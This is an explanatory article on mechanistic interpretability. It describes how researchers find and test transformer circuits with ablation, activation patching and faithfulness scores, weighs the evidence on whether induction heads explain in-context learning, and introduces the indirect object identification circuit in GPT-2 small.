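# Circuits found in transformers on synthetic tasks, and what they show about factual knowledge

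## What is a circuit, and how is one tested?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out one behaviour. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers. To find a circuit, researchers pick one thing a language model does reliably, such as repeating the right name at the end of a sentence, and search for the few components that are mostly responsible for it. They then test their claim by interfering with those components and measuring how the model's answer changes.

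Researchers found most of the well-known circuits in language models using short, artificial prompts. It is much less clear whether these circuits also help explain how a large model recalls a fact about the world. To judge that, readers need some familiarity with the parts of a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) and with the experiments researchers run on them.

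The idea started with vision models. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph": a set of features, such as a detector for curves or for dogs' heads, and the weights that connect them. They traced how the network builds its curve detectors from cruder ones in earlier layers, and found that the strong positive weights between the two are arranged in the shape of the curve. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues extended this approach to language models. They began with transformers of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them. According to *Circuit Discovery* (2024), a set of course notes by Yao and Prakash, most work before 2022 looked at single features or neurons,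 and in 2022 a few papers began to trace whole circuits from input to output on synthetic tasks.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually one token each, but the split can depend on whether a space comes first. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but otherwise two ("R" and "alph"). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

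GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers have done much of this work, has 12 layers. Each contains an attention layer, made of 12 attention heads that operate in parallel, and then an MLP layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update that layer $\ell$ makes to the residual stream $h$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

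where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention layer has added its part. Nothing in this equation overwrites anything. The vector at the end is therefore the original embedding plus the sum of everything that every head and MLP layer has added along the way, and this is why it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed. (A rescaling step, layer normalisation, complicates the sum a little. Researchers mostly absorb it into the neighbouring weights.)

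Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work splits into two separable parts. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") determines where the head attends: it compares the vector at the current position, the query side, with the vector at each earlier position, the key side, and yields a set of weights that sum to one. The OV matrix ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from there and in what form it adds it to the stream. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $x_j$ is the residual stream at $j$, the head adds

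$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. Take a head that copies names. Its QK matrix might put nearly all the weight on the position of "Mary", and its OV matrix would then turn the vector found there into a push towards "Mary" as the next word. A later head can thus depend on an earlier one in three ways, since the earlier head may have altered the later one's query, its keys or its values. Changes to queries and keys alter where the later head attends, and changes to values alter what it carries.

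An MLP layer applies the same nonlinear transformation to the vector at each position separately, so it doesn't move information between positions. Barez and colleagues describe MLP layers as the place where models often transform features and retrieve factual knowledge. These layers, which Elhage and colleagues set aside in 2021, therefore matter most for facts.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Circuit studies usually track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, perhaps because it detects that some name should come next, does not change the logit difference. The scale is logarithmic, so a difference of 3 means that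 the model gives the right name about 20 times the probability of the wrong one.

### The circuit as a subgraph

A transformer can be represented as a graph. Each attention head and each MLP layer is a node, and an edge runs from one node to another if the second reads what the first added to the residual stream. Because all components add their outputs to this one shared sum, nearly every component has an edge to every later one. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) writes the model as a graph $G=(N,E)$, with nodes $N$ and edges $E$, and a circuit as a subgraph $C=(N_C,E_C)$, with $N_C \subseteq N$ and $E_C \subseteq E$.

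Researchers choose how finely to divide a model into nodes. Olah and colleagues used features. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small picks out an indirect object, used whole attention heads at particular token positions. Studies also differ in what they keep when they test a circuit. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), most keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, while a stricter test keeps only the connections in the circuit. The paper treats "circuit" as an operational term because what a study finds depends on how it draws the graph, selects edges and scores the result.

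### Removing a component

Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something else. The result depends on what they replace it with.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant, so zeroing it damages the model for reasons unrelated to the task. They found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt and keeps the rest.

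The choice of prompts to average over affects what information an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", in which one name always occurs twice. If they had averaged over these sentences, the ablated heads would still have carried the information that some name was repeated, which is much of what the model needs. So they averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names.

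Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. The later layers then receive the kind of vector they receive in normal operation, whereas an average of many vectors may be unlike anything the model produces.

### Activation patching

If the other prompt is a carefully matched one, resampling becomes a much sharper tool. Activation patching copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

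1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on a counterfactual prompt, which is matched to the clean one but changed so that the information needed for the answer is missing or different. Record the logits.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored clean version. Record how far the logits move back towards the clean answer.

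In this example, the clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John, and the counterfactual is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". The table gives invented results for three imaginary heads, A, B and C, with B in a later layer than A. The last column normalises each result so that the counterfactual run is 0 and the clean run is 1, as Zhang and Nanda also do.

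| Run (invented numbers) | Logit difference, Mary minus John | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 3.0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual prompt | −3.0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, with head A's clean output | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Counterfactual, with head B's clean output | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Counterfactual, with head C's clean output | −3.6 | −0.1 |

For head A, the calculation is (0.6 − (−3.0)) / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 3.6 / 6.0 = 0.6. The results for heads A and B add up to 1.3, more than the whole effect, because head B's clean output comes from a run in which A was also clean. Whatever A passed on to B is therefore counted under both. Head C works against the right answer. Such heads exist in GPT-2 small, and Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because a measure based on the probability of the right answer can miss them.

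The direction of copying affects what the test shows. The example pastes clean outputs into a counterfactual run ("denoising"), which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Pasting counterfactual outputs into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the counterfactual prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron does. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour on its own,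 noising one of them changes nothing, while denoising finds both. Real models contain backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the usual ones (self-repair), so a component that looks unimportant under noising may have a backup.

A patch can only reveal components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that deal with which leader it is but misses those that only register that the answer should be a country. In the sentence about the store, replacing the second "John" with an unrelated name tests for components that detect a repeated name, while replacing all the names tests for the widest range of components. They suggest narrow changes for exploring and wide ones for confirming a hypothesis.

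Some researchers have added random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of using a matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches and found that they can pick out different components. With noise, one head in GPT-2 small that helps the model detect a repeated name appeared harmful. They suggest, with tentative evidence, that noise pushes the network into states that never occur on real text. They recommend swapping words, which has largely become the norm.

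### Path patching

Patching head A changes the input of everything after it, so we can't tell from the result which route A's effect takes to the answer. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to identify the route. They replace a head's output only along the direct route to a chosen receiver, such as the logits or the queries of a particular later head, and block routes through other attention heads. Everything after the receiver then runs as normal.

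To continue with invented numbers, suppose that sending head A's clean output only to the logits directly raises the logit difference from −3.0 to −2.7, an effect of 0.05, while sending it only to head B's queries raises the difference to 0.3, an effect of 0.55. Head A then affects the output mostly by changing where head B attends. Ordinary patching could not distinguish this from another arrangement that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, in which A acts on the output directly while B reads A's signal and boosts it.

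*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from single routes to any set of routes. In effect, each route through the network gets its own copy of the input. The routes that a hypothesis marks as important get the original prompt, and all the others get the counterfactual one. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. But a network of two simple layers, each of which adds its result to a running sum, already has four routes, and every further layer doubles the number. Researchers therefore start with coarse patches and use path patching only on the components that those patches suggest are important.

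### Faithfulness

Patching finds candidates one at a time. To test a complete circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour is left. This is faithfulness, and the usual normalised form, which Rai and colleagues use, is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\text{empty})}{m(G)-m(\text{empty})}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference over a set of test prompts, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and "empty" is the model with all components ablated, typically by replacing their outputs with those from the counterfactual prompt.

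With the same invented values of 3.0 for the full model and −3.0 for the empty circuit, a circuit that reaches 2.4 on its own has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.9. If a different kind of counterfactual left the empty circuit at 0, the same circuit score would give a faithfulness of 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. Faithfulness scores from studies with different baselines are therefore not directly comparable.

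A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's logit difference, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit. Scores can fall outside this range. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.6 would score 1.1, beating the full model, which can happen when the circuit leaves out parts, like head C, that reduce the logit difference. A circuit with a logit difference of −3.6 would score −0.1, because it favours the wrong name more strongly than the empty baseline does. Barez and colleagues warn that the score can take almost any value when the full model barely beats the baseline, because the denominator is then close to zero.

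The full model has a faithfulness score of 1 by definition, so a high score is only informative if the circuit is small. Researchers commonly look for the smallest set of edges that scores about 0.8, now mostly using automated methods. Faithfulness also doesn't measure whether the circuit includes every component the model uses (completeness) or whether it includes unused ones (minimality).

Averaging can also hide a circuit's errors. If the circuit overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the other half, the errors can cancel and leave a score close to 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this in their main measure by taking the size of the error on each prompt before averaging, which makes the test harder to pass.

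### Why researchers chose artificial tasks

The prompts for these experiments must meet several requirements. The logit difference requires a right answer and a wrong answer of one token each, because a name that splits into two tokens would spread the answer over two predictions. Patching requires a counterfactual that lines up with the original word for word, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Averaging requires hundreds of such pairs. Ordinary text almost never contains them, but a template can generate them. Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using only single-token names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small's mistakes, uses the same task for similar reasons. Success is easy to score, and the prompts vary only in ways the experimenter controls.

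Wang and colleagues also chose the task because a person can write down an algorithm for it: find all the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Researchers then know what to look for inside the model, and can notice when a component does something the algorithm doesn't call for. There is probably no equally short algorithm for answering a history question.

Other popular tasks have the same structure. Rai and colleagues list sums such as "10 + 50 =", restricted to numbers that are single tokens, and prompts that state what each of several boxes contains, then ask the model to name the object in one of them.

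This control also makes the result narrow. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour as a set of inputs and outputs on one specific dataset, so the dataset is part of what is being explained. They warn that an explanation accurate on one dataset will not in general hold on another. Strictly, then, a circuit found with the Mary-and-John sentences applies only to those 15 templates.

In the simplest task, the prompt is a string of tokens with no grammar or meaning. Part of the string begins to repeat, in the pattern A B … A, and the model has to continue it with B. The attention heads that do this, called induction heads, formed the first well-understood circuit in transformer research.

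## What are induction heads, and do they explain learning from the prompt?

Given the text A B … A, an induction head finds the earlier A and copies the B that followed it as the next token. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers and worked out from the weights how they operate. In 2022, many of the same researchers made the much broader claim that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning (a model's use of earlier text in the prompt to predict later text better) in transformers of any size. The account of the mechanism has held up well, but the broader claim now looks weaker, especially for learning a new task from a few examples, which is what most people now mean by in-context learning.

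### How the two layers work together

Take the sequence A B C D A, where each letter stands for one token and the model has to predict the sixth.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the position before it, and copies across information about the token there. The residual stream at position 2 started out as B and now also contains "preceded by A". Position 3 contains C and "preceded by B", and so on.
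2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at position 5 comes from the token at that position, which is A. Its keys come from the "preceded by" information that the first layer added. The query therefore matches the key at position 2. It doesn't match position 1, where A itself stands, because nothing there says "preceded by A".
3. The head's OV matrix takes the token at position 2, which is B, and adds a vector to the stream at position 5 that raises B's logit.

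If B does come next, the same steps at position 6 lead to C, so the two heads can repeat a passage of any length. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the special start token at the beginning of the prompt and adds almost nothing.

In one two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues measured how much first-layer heads altered the queries, keys and values of second-layer heads. They found a significant effect only on keys, and only from a single first-layer head. Most of the heads did not interact. Position embeddings allow a second way to build an induction head, but this model used the version with shifted keys, and they report that large models do too.

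One layer is not enough because of step 2. In a one-layer model, no earlier head has added anything to the stream, so the key at position 2 can only reflect B and its position. The head could attend from A to B only if it had learned in training that those two tokens go together. One-layer models do learn many such fixed associations. For example, if "Paris" occurred earlier and the current word is "in", a head might make "Paris" a more likely next word because place names often follow "in", regardless of what followed "in" last time. An induction head uses the token that followed A earlier in the prompt, so it also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

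Elhage and colleagues tested their model's induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words usually follow which are useless. The heads still attended to the right positions. The researchers also checked the weights. A matrix that mostly maps tokens onto themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching (QK) and copying (OV). The researchers had selected these heads for their large connection to the previous-token head, which could equally have been negative, so the selection did not guarantee positive eigenvalues.

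### What happens when the match is imperfect

The induction head never attends only to position 2. A softmax turns the match scores into attention weights: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the matching position has a score of $s$ and nine other positions have a score of 0, the matching position gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+9}$$

For $s=8$, the matching position gets 2981/2990 of the attention, or about 0.997, and the head copies almost nothing except B. For $s=3$, it gets 20.1/29.1, or about 0.69, and nearly a third of the attention goes to positions that don't match.

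That can improve predictions, as D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. An n-gram estimate predicts the next token by counting what followed the last few tokens earlier in the text. Earlier theoretical work had treated the match scores as infinitely large, in which case an induction head counts what followed each exact match. But long exact matches are rare. If the last five tokens have never occurred together, the count is zero for every continuation. Designers of classical language models therefore mixed in estimates from shorter contexts, a technique called smoothing.

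D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer induction circuit can do the same. In their construction, $k$ first-layer heads copy the tokens one step back, two steps back and so on up to $k$. The second-layer head then compares the last $k$ tokens of the prompt with the $k$ tokens before every earlier position. Each token that agrees adds to the score. If the prompt ends at position $T$, the score of an earlier position $j$ and the predicted probability of a token $m$ are

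$$s_j=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\beta_r\,[x_{T-r+1}=x_{j-r}] \qquad P(m)=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}\,[x_j=m]}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_r$ is the weight the circuit gives to agreement $r$ tokens back.

Suppose $k=2$ and the prompt contains ten earlier positions. At one of them both preceding tokens match, at three of them one token matches, and at six neither does. The attention then divides as follows, with the same $\beta$ for both tokens:

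| Earlier positions | Share of attention, β = 4 | Share of attention, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both tokens match (1 position) | 0.946 | 0.51 |
| One token matches (3 positions) | 0.052 | 0.34 |
| Neither matches (6 positions) | 0.002 | 0.15 |

With $\beta=4$, the circuit is close to counting exact matches. With $\beta=1.5$, it blends three estimates: what followed this exact pair of tokens, what followed similar pairs, and how common each token is overall. The proportions depend on the prompt, whereas Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the best-known classical method, fixes them in advance. If there is no exact match, the top row of the table is empty and the circuit relies on the partial matches without needing a special rule.

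To see whether training produces such circuits, D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous two. Standard two-layer models with MLP layers developed first-layer heads that copy from one and two positions back, and a second-layer head that spreads its attention over full and partial matches. In one version of the task, contexts that ended in the same symbol tended to have similar continuations, and the trained models accordingly gave more weight to the most recent token. A hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers predicted as well as they did. A start token can provide a different kind of smoothing by drawing a fixed share of attention, which has the effect of adding the same small count to every possible continuation.

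These experiments show that an induction head is not simply a lookup that either finds a match or fails. But they used a vocabulary of only five symbols, so they can't show how much smoothing happens in a large language model.

### The claim about in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because it is hard to read a mechanism from the weights of a large model with MLP layers. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of that token (copying). Random tokens prevent the model from using most of what it knows about language, but a head that passes this test may also do other things on natural text. Many later studies measure only prefix matching.

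Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis had to cover more than literal copying, because ordinary prompts don't consist of exact repetitions. They therefore proposed that heads in large models also complete patterns whose parts are merely similar, for instance in meaning. The partial matches of D'Angelo and colleagues are different, because each comparison is still between identical symbols. Olsson and colleagues observed heads that met the narrow definition of an induction head and also took part in quite abstract behaviour.

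The researchers measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. In 34 transformers, they tracked this measure during training and ran more than 50,000 attention-head ablations.

The score changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Early in training, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm) easier to predict than the 50th. The gap then grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training, in small and large models alike. With a gap of 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period as the change. Models with only one layer developed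 neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

In one passage from *Harry Potter*, the models got much better during this window at completing "Dursleys", which had already occurred several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One would expect this kind of mistake from a model that has just learned to copy.

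More than 75% of the final in-context learning appeared in the window, but Olsson and colleagues cautioned that something else could have caused both changes. For example, this may be when a model first learns to make attention heads in different layers work together, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. They had only about 15 training snapshots for the large models, so the timing there is approximate. A constant score also doesn't mean that the mechanism stayed the same. Models continue to improve at the 50th token, so maintaining the same gap from a better starting point probably takes more than it did at first.

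*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) reproduced the abrupt change without language. Its prompts are series of random vectors. The last vector correlates with only one earlier vector, at a random position, and the model has to output a transformed version of the vector that came after it. There are no associations to memorise. In transformers that solved the task, a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer appeared just as the loss dropped. The researchers then froze the attention layers of a trained model and retrained only its input and output embeddings on images of handwritten characters. The model quickly learned to classify the images from examples in the prompt. This suggests that the two heads form suddenly and aren't tied to one kind of data. But the task involves only copying, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary prediction depends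 on it.

Olsson and colleagues made the case stronger by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the previous position:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. Each key now contains information about the preceding token, so a single layer can do what normally takes two. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it, and they did. Models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual. The researchers took this as evidence that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and noted that bigger models could well have other mechanisms.

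Their most direct evidence came from ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared when they removed the induction heads. With MLP layers the result is harder to interpret, because in-context learning could also come from attention and MLP layers acting together. They had no ablations for their full-scale models. They graded their own evidence like this:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
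|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The lower right-hand cell is the one that matters for the models people use, and it is where the evidence is weakest.

### Learning a task is different from predicting later tokens

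Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several worked examples and the model applies the pattern to a new case. Olsson and colleagues used the term differently. They measured how much easier later tokens are to predict than earlier ones, because this doesn't depend on the choice of task.

The correct completion of the prompt "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Peru:" is "Lima", which does not appear in the prompt. An induction head at the last colon would attend to the words that followed the earlier colons and raise the probability of "Paris" and "Tokyo". To answer correctly, the model has to infer that the task is to name capitals and then recall Peru's.

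Hendel and colleagues in 2023 and Todd and colleagues in 2024 suggested another mechanism for learning from the prompt. They found that a model forms a compact representation of the task, now usually called a function vector. If researchers add this vector to the residual stream, the model carries out the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples. The attention heads that carry this representation are called function-vector heads.

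Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they measured prefix matching on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated once. To find function-vector heads, they used a form of activation patching. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples, then inserted it into a run where the answers in the examples had been shuffled. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer.

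They then took the top 2% of heads on each measure. In seven of the 12 models the two groups did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. Yet the scores are related. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ordinary ablation is therefore misleading, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some heads that carry task information.

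Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They replaced the outputs of up to 20% of a model's heads with their averages, then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads when the top function-vector heads were not spared. When they were spared, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two types grew with model size. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

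The results were different on the score that Olsson and colleagues had used, which measures how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had no more effect than removing random heads. This last result fits poorly with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues reported in small models, and Yin and Steinhardt don't resolve the discrepancy.

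The comparison is slightly biased towards function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads by their causal effect on few-shot tasks, and induction heads by where they attend in random text, so one would expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot answers. The researchers used separate tasks for selecting heads and for most of the testing, which rules out the simplest form of this bias. The bias could still exaggerate the importance of function-vector heads, but it can't explain why induction heads had no more effect than random heads in the larger models.

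Induction heads may still help models develop the ability to learn from examples. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising long after they had formed. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers never saw a head change in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction is a simple mechanism that a model learns first and partly replaces later. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which is a difficulty for this conjecture.

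### Ablations that seem to support induction heads

Other studies have found that removing induction heads does hurt few-shot learning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) reports that Crosbie and Shutova (2025) removed a small fraction of the strongest induction heads and cut the benefit of few-shot examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. The benefit also shrank on ordinary language tasks.

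This result is consistent with the measurements of Yin and Steinhardt, who also saw damage when they removed induction heads, including those that do both jobs. They argue that earlier studies, including this one, credited induction heads with the effects of these dual-purpose heads. Abstract patterns are also closer to literal repetition than most language tasks are, so induction heads could plausibly matter more for them.

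A newer result on speech has the same problem. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that processes both text and audio. They gave it one or more written sentences with recordings, then a new sentence to speak. Zeroing the output of the 50 heads with the strongest prefix matching sharply reduced the share of words it got right, while zeroing 50 random heads had little effect. Zeroing the 50 heads that attended most to other earlier tokens helped slightly, so the damage can't simply come from losing any 50 active heads. But Pouw and colleagues did not measure function-vector scores, so their induction heads may include heads that carry the task.

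Sabry and Belz tested whether training that encourages induction heads improves few-shot learning, as it should if induction heads drive it. They trained models of 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, some on natural text only and others on natural text mixed with copying exercises of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, each natural text had a 50% chance of coming with an exercise, and this fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions of the training reversed the second 20 tokens or mixed the two kinds of exercise. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

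The exercises made little difference to few-shot scores on standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the best mixed version scored 24.3 and the model trained only on natural text scored 24.2. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the models performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at the largest.

Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism doesn't necessarily make a model depend on it. I'd qualify this because the exercises didn't consistently strengthen induction heads. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network with the exercises than without. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had earlier and stronger induction heads. So the largest models, where few-shot performance differed most, aren't an example of the exercises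 increasing induction without improving learning from the prompt.

In their ablations, they removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, which is a single head in models this narrow, and compared this with removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in few-shot performance on the 19 simpler tasks, relative to the intact model.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copying exercises: induction heads removed | With copying exercises: random heads removed |
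|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in every model, and the harm was greatest in models that had never seen the exercises. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises produce several redundant induction heads, so losing a few matters less. The results are noisy, however, and removing random heads improved one model by 17%. Sabry and Belz also did not exclude function-vector heads from the removal, even though the 19 tasks come from the collection that Todd and colleagues used to study function vectors. The drops of 15–23% are therefore an upper estimate of what induction alone contributes.

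### Models that reuse their layers

Architecture also affects how much a model relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models in the 3-billion-parameter class, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The second, a "grown" model, started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers from its middle; the copies were then trained separately. The third, a "looped" model, had 28 distinct layers and ran eight of them twice.

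Kapl and colleagues used Yin and Steinhardt's method, ablating heads of one type while sparing the top heads of the other. In all three models, ablating function-vector heads did more to reduce few-shot performance on 19 tasks, while ablating induction heads did more to reduce the model's advantage in predicting later tokens. These results reproduce the earlier split in models with new architectures and are some of the best evidence that the two measures of in-context learning depend on different heads.

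The grown and looped models did rely more on induction heads than the ordinary one, on both measures, when the researchers removed larger fractions of heads. When they removed 9% of heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the early part of a text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing over a context of 4,096 tokens. Induction heads eventually became the more important type for predicting later tokens in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one.

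A plausible reason is that duplicating layers spread copies of induction heads through the grown model. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two that had already formed in the original four layers. A model's reliance on induction heads is therefore partly an accident of how it was built, so a result from one architecture may not carry over to another.

### What copying can and cannot account for

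The mechanism is well established. Attention heads in different layers can combine to continue A B … A with B for arbitrary tokens, and researchers have traced how they do it in the weights of small models. Whether this explains in-context learning depends on how the term is defined. If it means that models predict later tokens better than earlier ones, induction heads explain nearly all of the effect in small attention-only models and an uncertain share in larger ones. If it means few-shot learning, induction heads play at most a minor role in the best-controlled ablations of models above a billion parameters, except perhaps as an early stage in training.

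We also know, without running an ablation, that copying can only supply what the prompt contains. In the example about capitals, "Lima" is not in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's weights, whichever heads identify the task.

Kapl and colleagues trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained labelled examples of the character in question, and each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could answer correctly either by copying the label from the prompt or by recalling it from memory. To tell these apart, the researchers tested the models on new characters with arbitrary labels, which the models could get only from the prompt, and on familiar characters that were missing from the prompt. The ability to use the prompt rose early in training, then gradually declined as the models came to rely on memorised labels.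 The grown and looped models kept more of this ability than an ordinary model of the same depth, but were worse at recalling labels from memory.

Induction heads can have a broader role than their name might suggest. In the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to pick an indirect object, induction heads help signal where a repeated name occurred, and other heads copy the indirect object.

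## How does GPT-2 small pick the indirect object?

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), because "Mary", who receives the drink, is the indirect object of the second clause. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour back from the model's output and attributed it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In their account, early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, middle heads use this to steer attention away from "John", and late heads copy the remaining name.

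### The sentences and the baseline

In all 15 templates, two people are together somewhere, and then one gives or says something to the other. Wang and colleagues drew the names from a list of 100 English first names. They used each template in two versions, one with the answer mentioned first ("Mary and John … John") and one with it mentioned second ("John and Mary … John"), so a model that always chose the name mentioned first would be right only half the time.

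GPT-2 small does much better than that. Its mean logit difference is 3.56, so it typically gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. It ranks the right name higher in 99.3% of the sentences. The right name gets a probability of 0.49 on average, and most of the rest goes to words other than the two names. Those words don't affect the logit difference.

The baseline for ablations is the average activation over sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The researchers also used individual sentences of this kind as counterfactuals for path patching. The experiments therefore identify heads that respond to the repeated name but miss any that only detect that a name should come next.

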